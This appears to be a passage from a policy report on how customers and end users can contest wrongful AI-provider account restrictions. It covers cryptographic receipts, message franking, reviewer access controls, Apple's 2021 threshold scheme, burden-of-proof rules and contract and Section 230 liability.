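That evening, the provider signs the root, 60, and sends it to the laboratory. To prove later that question C is genuine, the laboratory reveals C's text and random number, the commitment 63 for D, and the result 42 for A and B. The provider calculates C's commitment, 7, from the text and random number, combines it with 63 to get 45, and combines 42 with 45 to get 60. It has verified C and learned nothing about the other three questions. If the laboratory had edited C so that its commitment became 8, the final result would be 75 instead of 60.

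Anyone with a calculator could forge a match in this toy arithmetic, but nobody knows a practical way to do so with a modern hash function. The proof would also stay short for the laboratory's 30,000 monthly exchanges, needing about 15 hashes for each exchange opened.

### What encrypted messaging has already solved

Messaging companies have already faced the authenticity problem. When someone reports an abusive message on an end-to-end encrypted service, the company cannot tell whether the sender wrote it or the person reporting it made it up. Facebook introduced a solution called *message franking* for its Secret Conversations in 2016. Paul Grubbs, Jiahui Lu and Thomas Ristenpart defined the security properties it needs in *Message Franking via Committing Authenticated Encryption* (2017).

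The sender's app uses a random number to make a commitment to the message, and sends the commitment along with the encrypted text. Facebook cannot read the message, but it adds a tag to the commitment using its own secret key. The recipient's app decrypts the message and checks that it matches the commitment. To report the message, the recipient sends Facebook the text, the random number and the tag, and Facebook checks that all three are consistent.

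The system has to prevent recipients from reporting messages that nobody sent, and prevent senders from sending messages that recipients can read but cannot report. Facebook's first design failed to do the second. *SoK* (2022), a survey of moderation in encrypted systems, describes an attack that made reports of an abusive attachment fail. Researchers have since designed versions with proofs of security, so an AI provider would have existing designs to start from.

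*Outside Looking In* (2022) argues that franking leaves the promise of encryption intact because a participant in the conversation chooses to reveal the message. But the sender can then no longer deny to the company that they wrote it. Facebook's tag limits this loss of deniability, since only Facebook can check the tag. Anyone could check a signed receipt of the kind the laboratory needs, including an adjudicator, but also a journalist or competitor who obtained stolen records. A customer worried about leaks might prefer a tag that only the provider and the adjudicator can check.

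Committing to the text is easier for an AI provider than for Facebook, because the provider's software sees the question and can commit to it directly. Facebook never sees the text and depends on the recipient's app to test the commitment. But getting a complete record is harder for the AI provider, because the accused opens the record in an account appeal and may want to leave out the worst of it, whereas a victim reporting a message wants the moderator to see the worst.

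### Why completeness is harder to prove

A receipt proves that one exchange took place as the laboratory says. It doesn't prove that the laboratory has handed over everything that matters.

A report can mislead by omitting messages, even when every message it includes is real. In *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging*, Namavari and Ristenpart (2025) give an example in which Alice reports a chat with Bob but omits the first message. Bob's reply to that message then appears to mock a loss she mentioned later. Ordinary franking cannot reveal the omission, and neither can timestamps, because a moderator who sees messages from 10:01 and 10:05 cannot tell whether another was sent at 10:03.

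One solution is for the platform to keep two counters for each person, one for messages sent and one for messages received, and to authenticate the current values whenever either changes. If Alice reports her seventh and ninth messages, the moderator can see that one is missing between them. The platform numbers the messages because a dishonest app could lie about their order. A recipient's app also confirms that each message arrived intact, which lets people include their own messages in a report without the other person's cooperation.

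Serial numbers on the laboratory's receipts would serve the same purpose. If the laboratory submits receipts 41, 42 and 44, the provider knows that 43 exists. But Namavari and Ristenpart assume that the platform reports the order honestly, and in an appeal the platform is the accuser. The laboratory should therefore get each receipt immediately and keep it. If the provider later tried to renumber the exchanges, it would contradict the receipts it had already signed.

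A gap in the numbering shows that an item is missing, but not what it contains. Number 43 might contain instructions for a weapon or a hospital patient's diagnosis, which a customer has good reason to withhold. If the laboratory has lost the text, nobody can recover it from the commitment.

The provider and the laboratory also have to agree on what a complete record includes. The student may have used two access keys, a colleague's identifier or another company's model. The provider's receipts cannot show what the student asked another company's model. Requiring the laboratory to reveal everything it sent over a month would settle more doubts, but it would destroy the confidentiality that the monitoring was meant to protect.

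A narrower requirement is more practical. When the monitoring system raises a flag, it could build a hash tree from exactly the exchanges it considered and sign the root together with the number of exchanges. The laboratory would then have to reveal those four exchanges and no others, and anyone could tell from the signed number if it left one out. It could also volunteer the forty questions surrounding them, with receipts, if they showed that the work concerned a vaccine. If the system had linked the four exchanges to another customer's requests, that customer's part of the tree could remain closed, but the laboratory would then be answering an accusation it could only partly see.

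This makes the record complete enough to decide whether the flag was right. The record cannot show that the laboratory has never done anything wrong, but an employee could not tell that from reading a flagged conversation either.

### Whether the cost of an appeal deters innocent customers

Even with perfect receipts, an appeal requires the customer to disclose confidential information, and customers with the most confidential work have the most to lose. Suppose a laboratory values restoring its account at $20,000 and thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, so the appeal is worth $12,000 to it. If it expects the disclosure to cost $15,000, perhaps because a competitor might learn about an unpatented vaccine, it will not appeal even though it is innocent. A front company with an invented project has no confidential research to protect, so it will appeal even for a 10% chance of winning, which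 is worth $2,000 if it values the account equally.

A burdensome appeal process may discourage the customers it should help. It would also distort the statistics, because a provider could present a low number of appeals as a sign of accuracy. It is hard to measure how often customers are discouraged, since those that don't appeal seldom record why. Namavari and Ristenpart cite research in which users of messaging services wanted more control over which parts of a private conversation moderators see. Those users were reporting abuse, but someone defending an account has at least as much reason to want that control.

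A customer whose daily work depends on the account is less free to refuse disclosure, even if, as defenders of disclosure can reply, it may share as little as it likes. A provider can greatly weaken the objection by offering the least intrusive appeal first. The laboratory would start with the automated recheck, which exposes nothing to a person, and go to an adjudicator only if that failed. It would show the text to the provider's own staff only if it preferred to. The provider should also avoid treating a refusal to disclose as a confession, whatever rule it applies when neither side can prove its case.

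### End users who do not hold the record

The doctoral student cannot do any of this alone, because the laboratory holds the logs, keys and receipts and decides whether to appeal. A patient using a hospital's chatbot is in an even weaker position and may not know about the block.

The customer may also have reasons not to help. OpenAI warns that repeated violations by an organisation's users can lead to the whole organisation losing access, and asks customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. Defending one patient against a flag could therefore put a hospital's service at risk for little benefit, and the hospital can avoid that risk by dropping the patient. An employer may even welcome a reason to get rid of a difficult employee.

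The patient cannot easily appeal to OpenAI without going through the hospital. OpenAI identifies the patient only by a hashed code, which the patient probably does not know, so neither can show that the block concerns this person. People with their own ChatGPT accounts can appeal directly, using a link OpenAI includes in the suspension email.

An app maker could fix much of this by passing on the notice and storing a copy of each receipt, with the random number and the text, on the user's device. The patient could then take the exchange to an adjudicator without the hospital's permission. In Europe, the patient could also ask the hospital for a copy of their data, if the hospital has kept any. A shared computer on a hospital ward is a poor place to store such records, and the laboratory may object to the student taking home its unpublished research. Letting an adjudicator order the customer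 to produce the four exchanges, and read them on the customer's premises, would avoid both problems.

### How the laboratory's case ends

With the request IDs, the biosafety officer finds the four exchanges in an afternoon. What happens next depends on which explanation is true.

If the student's questions were routine, the automated recheck might clear them immediately, or it might flag the same vocabulary that the original classifier did. If it flags them again, the laboratory goes to an adjudicator, who checks the four exchanges against the signed root and reads them alongside the protocol. The adjudicator finds that the third question, which had raised the score enough to trigger the flag, describes a standard step in testing a vaccine. The adjudicator reports that the exchanges did not support the flag, and the provider restores the account without reading them.

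If the student went well beyond the protocol, the same receipts prove the provider right. The laboratory can still argue that nineteen other researchers did nothing wrong and ask the provider to restrict only the student. That argument is much stronger if the laboratory attached user identifiers to its requests from the beginning.

If a thief used the laboratory's access key, genuine receipts make the laboratory look guilty because they prove that the questions came through its account. The evidence that clears it is outside the conversation. The requests may have come from an unfamiliar network at three in the morning, when the student's office computer was off, and the laboratory's own software may have no record of sending them. An adjudicator or a provider's employee could check these details without opening the conversation, but a program that rereads the text would miss them. The laboratory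 would cancel the stolen key and ask for access under a new one.

The student may find it harder to regain access than the laboratory would. If OpenAI were the provider and had blocked the student's identifier, it could accept that the flag was wrong and still have no way to unblock that identifier. The laboratory would have to give the student a new one, which is also how a customer would help a banned user get back in.

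## Letting a human look in limited cases

An appeal is easiest when the customer still has the conversation and is willing to share it. Some companies also let staff check a flag by opening content they cannot read by default, but only under fixed conditions. Company policy, law or the encryption itself can set those conditions, and some are much easier to loosen than others.

### Anthropic's controls on retained conversations

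When its 30-day retention rule began in June 2026, Anthropic let its approved reviewers open a retained conversation only if an automated system had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. The reviewers' software prevented them from exporting, copying or downloading the text. A tamper-proof log recorded each access, and reviewers could not suppress the entries.

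The written request would have suited the virology laboratory because Anthropic already held the four exchanges. The laboratory could have asked a reviewer to read them without proving its own copy was genuine.

Anthropic soon changed its description of these controls. By late July, it gave a flag for "potential harm" as one example of when a person might read a conversation, and it no longer mentioned the customer's written request or the block on exporting text. In June, it had promised to delete conversations after 30 days unless a safety investigation or a legal duty required otherwise. Under the new wording, which Anthropic still used in October, an automated flag was enough to keep them longer. Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to keep flagged prompts and responses for up to two years, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). But in Anthropic's *Covered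 Models*, updated in November, the exception is again a safety investigation or a legal duty.

These edits show that a company can rewrite conditions of this kind in a few weeks. They leave unclear whether reviewers now read more, and the export block may still exist. Longer storage may also help a wrongly accused customer, because the evidence may still be available when the appeal begins.

### What the access log shows

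Eligible customers can receive a record of each time an Anthropic employee views their content. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* explained in June that each entry gives the time, the employee's department, a reason and the message ID, but not the employee's name. Entries arrive within two business days.

If the laboratory had saved the message IDs with its own records, it could use the four entries marked "safety_review" to find the four exchanges. The log would therefore supply much of what a vague notice leaves out. However, it has no field for the reviewer's conclusion, so the laboratory would know that someone had read the student's questions but not whether that person found them dangerous.

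The June version listed two reasons for access: a safety review and an incident affecting the customer. In it, Anthropic also promised to preserve content beyond the usual period only after a person had viewed it. By November, Anthropic listed four reasons. The two new ones, preserving content for a policy investigation or for a child safety report, may only describe existing practice more precisely. The more important change is that an automated system can now preserve content that nobody has read.

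Preservation also weakens the customer's control over encryption. According to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*, a customer can cut off Anthropic's access to the data within about an hour by disabling its key. But this does not affect preserved messages, because Anthropic re-encrypts them without using the customer's key. Still, the customer learns of each preservation from the log.

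Anthropic is testing a way for customers to verify the log themselves, using signed records and the kind of hash proofs described earlier for receipts. Two of the checks, described in transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, confirm that the log includes a particular entry and that each new version still contains everything in the old one. A customer could therefore detect a deleted entry but not a view that was never logged, so it has to trust Anthropic's internal software to log every view. The customer's cloud provider separately records uses of the encryption key, but Anthropic's systems hold the key in memory for short periods, so one employee's viewing may not appear as a separate entry in those records.

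Anthropic does not offer the log to consumers, or to companies that run a platform on Claude for their own users. A patient using a hospital chatbot that runs on Claude would probably never learn that someone had read the conversation.

### The exception for child abuse images

A provider cannot drop some exceptions. OpenAI's exception for suspected child abuse images, which applies even under zero data retention, is based on section 2258A of the US federal criminal code.

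Under that section, an online provider that gains actual knowledge of apparent child abuse material must report it to the clearing house NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible. A very large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time. OpenAI says its reports may include the illegal content and information about the user and the child. NCMEC reviews each report and sends it to the police.

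The statute does not require an employee to look at the image before reporting it, but whether one does can affect whether the police need a warrant. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that the police needed a warrant to open files that Google had reported after a hash match, because no Google employee had viewed them. Other appeals courts have disagreed. Looking first also spares innocent people a police report based only on a classifier's mistake, although the San Francisco father's case shows that reviewers can miss the explanation for a picture.

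Lawmakers can widen the exception. In 2024, Congress extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and the online enticement of minors, both of which can take place entirely in text. It also required providers to preserve what they report for a year, up from 90 days. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks American states to make sure their laws cover AI-generated and digitally altered images, and to clarify when an attempt is a crime. People try to generate such images by typing prompts, so a law on attempts could give providers a reason to keep flagged text as well as pictures.

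Each of these changes has a serious purpose. The exception is also easier to justify for images than it would be for biology, because a reviewer can often recognise an abusive image from the image alone but would learn much less from four questions about how a virus enters cells.

### Apple's locked photographs

Apple tried to use encryption to enforce the condition for access. Under a plan it described that August (Apple, 2021), its staff could see nothing in a person's iCloud photo library until the library contained about 30 matches with known child abuse images.

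The plan relied on *threshold secret sharing*, which divides a key into pieces so that a chosen number of pieces reveal the key and any smaller number reveal nothing. Suppose the key is 7 and two pieces should be enough to recover it. The phone picks a random slope, say 4, which gives this line:

*y* = 7 + 4*x*

Each piece is a point on the line, such as (1, 11) or (3, 19). Someone who has only (1, 11) can draw a line through it in any direction, so the key could be any number. Someone with both points can calculate the slope, (19 − 11) / (3 − 1) = 4, and work back to 7. To require 30 pieces, the phone replaces the line with a curve that has 29 random coefficients:

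*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*₂₉*x*²⁹

Here *s* is the key. Thirty points determine the curve, while 29 leave every value of *s* equally possible. Real systems calculate with remainders, as in the earlier hash tree example, so that the points reveal nothing about the key's size.

Pinkas (2021), in *A Review of the Cryptography Behind the Apple PSI System*, describes how Apple combined this with two layers of encryption:

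1. When the phone uploads a photo, it calculates a fingerprint that survives resizing and cropping, and compares it in encrypted form with a list of known abuse images. The phone does not learn the result.
2. It encrypts a low-resolution copy of the photo with a secret key that it uses for the whole account.
3. It seals that copy, together with one piece of the key, in an outer layer that Apple's server can open only if the photo matches the list.
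4. Each match gives Apple one more piece. With enough pieces, Apple can rebuild the key and view the copies of the matching photos. The outer layer still protects all the others.

The phone also sent dummy matches, so Apple could not count the real ones in an account below the threshold. No manager at Apple could have made an exception for a suspicious account with 12 matches, because the company would not have known the number and could not have opened the matches.

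### The one-in-a-trillion claim and the human check

Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion (per year, according to its launch announcement). In separate tests, its software produced three false matches among 100 million ordinary photographs and none among about 500,000 pornographic images. Apple then assumed one false match per million photos, about 33 times the rate measured on ordinary photographs, and chose the threshold based on that assumption.

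The calculation is correct if the mistakes are independent. At that assumed rate, a library of five million photos would contain five false matches on average, and the chance of 30 or more would be about three in 100 trillion. But people often take dozens of nearly identical pictures, and the software was meant to give similar pictures the same fingerprint. If one photo in a burst of 40 matched by mistake, the other 39 might too. Open Privacy, a Canadian research group, also objected that nobody outside Apple knew what the 100 million test photos showed, and that the software might not treat all kinds of images alike.

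Apple's design added two checks after the threshold. A second, different fingerprint would check the low-resolution copies, to catch harmless pictures that someone had altered to fool the first. An employee would then look at them. The technology blog Educated Guesswork pointed out that the copies had to be clear enough for a person to compare with the real image. If the pictures showed abuse, the employee would disable the account and report it to NCMEC. If they did not, the account would stay open and engineers would look for the fault.

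The lock kept overcurious reviewers from opening accounts below the threshold. Requiring a reviewer before the software could close an account protected users if the software was faulty.

A threshold would work less well for AI monitoring. Twenty virologists whose vocabulary a classifier misreads could collect 30 wrong flags in a day, because the classifier's errors all have the same cause. Someone who needs only one dangerous answer might never reach the threshold.

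### Why Apple withdrew the plan

MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reported that security researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, feared governments would use the system for mass surveillance. Apple replied that it would refuse any request to search for other material. It also planned to use only fingerprints supplied by child safety organisations in at least two countries, and auditors could check this.

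That October, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) argued in *Bugs in our Pockets* that searching people's own devices for illegal material, in general, creates serious security and privacy risks for everyone, while its help to the police is doubtful. Such scanning can fail, criminals can evade it and governments can abuse it. They also rejected the claim that it is safer because part of it runs on the user's device. In their view, people need to feel safe when they write notes and keep family photographs on their phones.

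Apple's encryption kept the company from looking until there were enough matches, but it didn't limit what counted as a match. A different list would have made the same software search for something else, and the only safeguards against that were Apple's policy, the two-country rule and the reviewers. Researchers also extracted the fingerprinting software from iPhones within two weeks of the announcement and produced different images with the same fingerprint.

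The blog post *A (late) Layman’s Overview of the Technology Behind Apple’s CSAM Detection* noted at the time that Apple had postponed the launch in September 2021. Apple confirmed in December 2022 that it had dropped the plan. In an August 2023 letter to a child safety group, Erik Neuenschwander, who led Apple's work on user privacy, gave reasons similar to the critics'. He wrote that scanning everyone's private data would give thieves new weaknesses to exploit, and that searching for one kind of content could open the way to bulk surveillance. Apple had concluded that the secret sharing, in which it had found no flaw, could not control later demands to use the system for something else.

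### Splitting the key with an outside body

Secret sharing can also divide control between organisations. The provider holds one piece of a record's key and an outside body, such as a regulator or an independent adjudicator, holds the other, so neither can read the record alone. Each record needs its own key; otherwise, agreeing to open one exchange would expose the whole account. The two organisations could combine their pieces inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) that shows the text only to the outside body's reader, so the provider's staff still could not read it.

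The scheme would be much more useful if the customer held a third piece and any two pieces were enough to open the exchange. The laboratory and the adjudicator could then open it even if the provider preferred to leave the restriction in place. The provider and the adjudicator could open it if the customer were a front company that refused to cooperate.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to offer this. The nearest common product is Google Cloud's Access Approval, which lets customers approve or deny a Google employee's request to reach their data. A customer can, for example, permit only requests related to a support case it opened. But if an event meets strict emergency criteria, Google can go ahead without the customer's approval, and the log records the access as "auto approved".

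In 1993, the American government proposed splitting the keys to the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. Two federal agencies would each have held half of every chip's key and released it to investigators with legal authority. Both agencies belonged to the same government, so a caller who distrusted that government gained little from the split. In 1994, the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed how to use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access. The plan failed within a few years.

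A split key for AI records could fail less noticeably if the outside body approved every request. That body would need enough staff to examine each case and a budget independent of the provider.

| Design | What opens the content | Who holds the keys | What the reviewer sees | What the log shows | How the exception could grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's retained data | A flag; in June 2026, also the customer's written request | Anthropic, or the customer if it chooses | The conversation | Each human view and each preservation, for eligible customers | Anthropic rewrites its conditions |
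| OpenAI's child abuse exception | An automated flag on an image | Not disclosed; OpenAI must be able to open the image | The image | No customer log disclosed | Lawmakers widen the reporting duty |
| Apple's 2021 plan | About 30 matches | The phone creates the key; matches give Apple the pieces | Low-resolution copies of matching photos | No log for users described | Someone changes the list or lowers the threshold |
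| Split key | Agreement between two key holders | Provider, outside body and perhaps the customer | The record they agree to open | Depends on the scheme | The outside body approves everything, or emergencies bypass it |

### Whether any exception is worth the risk

An exception that lets a human open flagged conversations affects people whose conversations are never flagged, because the provider has to store many of those in a form that someone can open. An intruder or a dishonest employee could use the same access, and a court could order the provider to use it. The provider's promise also changes from "we cannot read this" to "we will not read this unless certain conditions apply". Those conditions can change, and a bank that relied on Anthropic's in June had to read them again in July.

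A total ban on human review mostly harms people who are already in trouble. When an innocent customer has lost its records, or an end user's employer will not release them, no one can read the exchange and confirm that the flag was wrong. These people are few and seldom know of one another, so they have less influence over a product's design than the banks that ask for the ban.

The disagreement depends partly on how likely a breach is, as some invented numbers illustrate. In the earlier example with a million accounts, human review cleared 900 innocent customers. Suppose that keeping the conversations readable creates a 1% chance of a breach that exposes every account. On average, that means 10,000 exposed accounts for 900 corrected mistakes, and many customers would reject the exchange. If a split key reduced the chance to 0.01%, the average would fall to 100 exposed accounts, and the exception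 would look much better. Nobody has reliable figures for either risk, and some exposures would do far more harm than a lost account.

The conflict is much smaller when the accused customer asks for a human to read the record. If the laboratory holds its own record and chooses to open it, no other customer's conversation has to be made readable. Anthropic's original written-request rule came close to this. A provider could promise such a review without giving its staff the power to open a record against the customer's wishes.

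Opening a record without consent needs a stronger justification, such as evidence from outside the conversation that someone is in danger. An adjudicator with a separate key would then be a better reader than an employee of the company that raised the flag. The adjudicator could also use the key to help the doctoral student if the laboratory refuses to release the exchange.

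## Burden of proof, graduated restrictions and liability

Sometimes nobody can check a flag because the laboratory has deleted its logs and the stored copies have expired. The provider then has only the words "biological, high severity", but must still decide whether to restrict the account.

### How sure the provider has to be

Let *p* be the probability that the flagged account is misusing the service. For an average account, this equals the detector's precision. Let *C* be the harm of restricting an innocent account and *H* the harm of leaving a guilty one open. A restriction does its damage only if the customer is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Leaving the account open costs *pH* on average. The provider should restrict the account if *pH* is larger, which means:

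*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose a permanent ban would cost an innocent laboratory $200,000 in lost experiments and the work of moving to another provider. If the flag concerns spam that would do $50,000 of damage, the provider should be more than 80% sure before it bans anyone. If the flag concerns a pathogen that could do $10 billion of damage, the threshold falls to 0.002%, or 20 in a million. But in the earlier example, 100 in every million accounts were abusive before the system flagged any, so following the formula would mean closing every account.

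That absurd result comes from using the wrong *H*. *H* should include only the harm that a ban would prevent. Most would-be attackers would fail anyway, the model already refuses many dangerous requests, and a banned person may switch to another company's model. If banning 10,000 guilty accounts prevented one such attack, *H* would average $1 million and the threshold would be 17%. The flag in the earlier example, which is right 9% of the time, would then not justify a ban.

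The same flag could justify a three-day pause. If the pause cost an innocent laboratory $2,000 and prevented $100,000 of expected harm, the threshold for imposing it would be only 2%. This does not justify an endless series of pauses, because later ones prevent less harm and cost more. The first pause already interrupts a plan and gives the customer time to cancel a stolen key, and a laboratory that can wait three days may lose a grant if it waits a month.

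An average also overstates the case against a virologist. The hypothetical detector wrongly flagged 100 virology laboratories. If it also flagged one guilty laboratory, only about 1% of the flagged laboratories would be guilty, which is too few to justify even the pause. The provider should ask the laboratory for an explanation before imposing one.

All of these figures are guesses, and a provider could defend almost any ban by imagining a large enough disaster. Customers could dispute the values of *C* and *H* if the provider published those it uses for each kind of misuse.

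### Restrictions short of a ban

OpenAI already uses several milder restrictions, the mildest of which is withholding a single response to a biological or hacking request. It tells users that a notice about an additional check does not by itself mean they broke the rules. ChatGPT can also end a chat in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) describes a 24-hour suspension for people who ask for material that sexualises children, and possible permanent removal for repeat offenders.

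The temporary limits on hacking cover only models that OpenAI rates "High" or "Critical" for cybersecurity, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, so a restricted customer can apparently keep using the others. For customers with zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI may also block individual requests, sometimes partway through an answer. It says it may limit access "while activity is reviewed", but does not explain how it would review activity that its staff cannot read.

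A restriction that expires limits the damage from a mistake, even if nobody discovers the mistake or the affected user never appeals. But a guilty user can wait for the restriction to expire and try again.

A restriction on one feature can last longer than a full ban because it usually does less harm. A bank wrongly flagged as a biology risk would hardly notice losing help with virus experiments, but for a virology laboratory the same restriction would be almost as bad as a ban.

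A provider could reserve permanent bans for misuse that someone has confirmed with evidence beyond the flag. OpenAI does not clearly follow this rule, since it blocks an end user's safety identifier after a "high confidence policy violation" and has no way to unblock it.

Providers often treat repeated flags as confirmation. OpenAI warns that continued violations after a warning can lead to permanent closure. In the invented example, a second flag would raise the probability of guilt from 9% to 99% if the detector's mistakes were independent. But if the detector misreads a laboratory's vocabulary every time, the second flag adds no information and the probability stays at about 9%. A provider that counted both flags as violations could then ban the laboratory when the evidence justified only a pause.

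An unverified complaint on OpenAI's forum, *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, shows how a program might count one misunderstanding as many violations. The developer suspects that the trigger was a chat-moderation bot whose instructions described what it should delete. Such a bot might send the same instructions every time, and each request could count as a new violation. The suspension email mentioned an earlier warning, which the developer could not find.

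### Who has to prove the case

The formula determines how a provider should respond to a flag. If the evidence never improves, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof.

The provider could require users to disclose the conversation to win an appeal. This would hinder attackers, especially if signed receipts prevent them from editing the record. But innocent customers would lose if they have deleted the conversation or are not allowed to share it, and so would end users who do not hold the record. Appealing may also be risky because OpenAI says it may act against people who misuse its complaints process, for example with "manifestly unfounded notices". A provider that cannot read the conversation should hesitate to call an appeal unfounded.

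Alternatively, the provider could lose whenever it cannot produce evidence, much as the EU authorities did in *Kadi II*. Innocent customers could then win just by appealing, but so could attackers, who would have a strong reason to choose ZDR because it leaves the provider without evidence. A provider that kept losing might stop offering ZDR for its strongest models, which would hurt the banks and hospitals that need it.

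Under the third rule, a restriction lapses after a fixed period unless someone independently confirms the misuse. Confirmation might come from an adjudicator, the customer's own investigation or a victim's complaint. A second classifier trained on similar data should not count. Attackers can wait out the period. An innocent laboratory that triggers a three-day pause every month still loses 36 days a year, so the provider could require a new reason before pausing the same customer again.

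The 1,000 innocent and 99 guilty accounts in the earlier example can be used to compare the rules. Suppose half of each group appeals, 40% of the innocent customers who appeal can disclose a convincing record, and 20% of the guilty ones who appeal can fake one. Suppose also that the provider can find outside evidence against half of the guilty accounts and none of the innocent ones.

| Rule | Innocent accounts still restricted | Guilty accounts restored |
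|---|---|---|
| The user must disclose to win | 800 | About 10 |
| The provider loses if it cannot produce evidence | 500 | About 25 |
| The restriction lapses unless independently confirmed | 0, after the waiting period | About 50, after the waiting period |

Compared with compulsory disclosure, letting restrictions lapse spares 800 innocent customers a wrongful ban but lets in about 40 more guilty ones. If each wrongful ban does $200,000 of harm and each guilty account does $1 million, this avoids $160 million of harm and causes $40 million. Compulsory disclosure would do less harm if the average guilty account did more than $4 million of damage.

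Letting restrictions lapse therefore seems the best default, except for the most dangerous capabilities. A provider could restore the rest of the account and withhold those capabilities until the customer proves who it is and what work it has permission to do. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* programme already reviews security professionals before giving them fuller access to its hacking models. These identity checks expose much less than reviewing a conversation would, although a real laboratory can still employ a dangerous researcher. OpenAI also notes that approval does not automatically bring zero data retention (ZDR), so a customer may have to qualify for each separately.

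Time limits matter under any of these rules, because a slow appeal can turn a temporary restriction into a long one. Anthropic has warned banned users that its replies are taking longer than normal after a launch.

### What the contract offers a wrongly suspended customer

If the laboratory eventually proves its innocence, it may want compensation. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, its standard contract for businesses, lets the company suspend a customer if the law requires it, the customer violates the agreement or OpenAI's policies, or suspension is necessary to deal with a security emergency. OpenAI promises reasonable efforts to give notice first, but may act without notice when reasonably necessary. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, still name the Services Agreement as a governing contract, though individual clauses may have changed.

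The second ground, read literally, requires an actual violation, while Anthropic's commercial terms require only a reasonable belief. An innocent laboratory that was suspended could argue that OpenAI broke the contract, however convincing the flag looked. OpenAI might reply that its documentation, which customers agree to follow, warns about automated blocks.

OpenAI promises to cooperate in restoring access once it verifies that the customer "has resolved the condition requiring suspension". This requirement does not suit a laboratory that did nothing wrong, because it has no such condition to resolve.

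Winning might not bring much money either. The contract excludes lost profits and other indirect losses in most cases, and caps each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A laboratory paying $2,000 a month could recover at most $24,000, and a missed grant would probably count as an indirect loss. Neither limit applies to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so the laboratory would have a stronger claim if OpenAI had kept its account closed after learning that a bug caused the flag.

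The parties must try to settle informally, which can take 60 days, before going to arbitration. If OpenAI terminates the contract, any unpaid part of the customer's minimum spending commitment is due immediately. A wrongly terminated customer could therefore have to pay before an arbitrator hears its case.

These terms also affect how readily a provider restricts accounts. A ban costs the invented laboratory $200,000 and the provider perhaps $24,000 a year in fees. A provider that counted only its own loss would lower its threshold for a ban from 17% to about 2%, and would ban on a flag that is right 9% of the time. Lawsuits may also make providers quicker to ban. Technopolis News notes that OpenAI faces several that blame its technology for harming users, especially children. However, a provider also does not bear all the harm of a missed attack, which makes it less inclined to ban.

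A contract could reduce the imbalance by giving customers a fixed credit for each day an unconfirmed restriction lasts beyond, say, three days. Short pauses would still cost the provider little, but it would have a reason to resolve longer ones.

### Section 230 and claims over suspended accounts

A customer in the United States may also have to overcome Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996. The section bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. It separately protects a service that restricts material in good faith because it considers the material objectionable.

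Social media companies have often used the law to defeat claims over closed accounts. In *Murphy v. Twitter* (2021), a California appeals court rejected claims by Meghan Murphy, a writer Twitter had permanently banned over posts about transgender people. She argued that Twitter had broken its contract and its public promises. The court held that her claims challenged Twitter's decisions as a publisher, and that its terms let it suspend accounts for any reason.

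Specific promises can give a user a better case. The journalist Alex Berenson, whom Twitter banned in 2021 over posts about Covid vaccines, said that a senior executive had given him assurances about his account. A federal judge dismissed most of his claims in 2022 but let the contract claim proceed. Twitter then settled and restored the account. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not bar claims that Meta had broken a contractual promise to act against fraudulent advertisements. The ruling supports the argument that a company can be liable for breaking its promises about moderation, although the case did not concern a suspension.

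The law is harder to apply to the laboratory's case. A provider that answers private requests through an API does not publish them, so a claim over lost access may not treat it as a publisher. The provider could still argue that it restricted objectionable material in good faith. The laboratory might reply that nobody at the company had considered the material, because nobody could read it. Courts have not settled how either argument applies to an AI account.

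Even if Section 230 did not apply, a customer would still have to identify a promise that the provider broke. A contract that guaranteed request IDs, a deadline for appeals and automatic expiry would help the laboratory much more than a general promise to act reasonably.

### Who answers for the classifier

The provider designs the classifier and chooses the threshold, but its contracts make the customer responsible for much of what follows. OpenAI makes ZDR customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, and for any moderation and reporting that the law requires of them. Its Services Agreement also makes them responsible for all activity under their accounts, which could include activity by someone who stole the credentials. If an AI agent acts on a user's behalf, OpenAI's terms make the user responsible for supervising the agent and for its actions.

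Suppose OpenAI wrongly blocks a patient who uses a hospital's chatbot, and the patient sues OpenAI. Under the May 2025 agreement, the hospital must cover the cost of third-party claims related to its application. OpenAI could argue that this includes the patient's claim, even though OpenAI's classifier caused the wrongful block. The twelve-month cap does not apply to this obligation, so the hospital could owe OpenAI more for the patient's lawsuit than OpenAI could owe the hospital for the block.

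Critics object that responsibility is moving to the party with the least say over the classifier. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia made part of this argument when he said that ZDR shifts the burden of investigation to the customer. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that neither provider had disclosed its specific criteria for unsafe activity or published an independent audit of its design. Customers were therefore preparing to investigate alerts without knowing exactly what would trigger them. The article appeared in August, and OpenAI's documentation now refers to a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing, so more of the design may since have become public.

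The providers reply that customers asked for this control. OpenAI said it had heard "loud and clear" that customers needed predictability about how it would protect their content. Willing (2026), in *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*, quotes security and technology executives who say much the same. Sunil Agrawal, security chief at the software company Glean, says businesses will adopt AI only if they control their data.

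Customers complain that they have to keep records and investigate alerts, but a bank cannot reasonably exclude the provider's staff from reading its conversations and also expect them to do the investigating. The complaint about the classifier is harder to answer, because an encryption key lets a customer decide who reads a conversation but gives it no influence over the classifier's threshold or training data.

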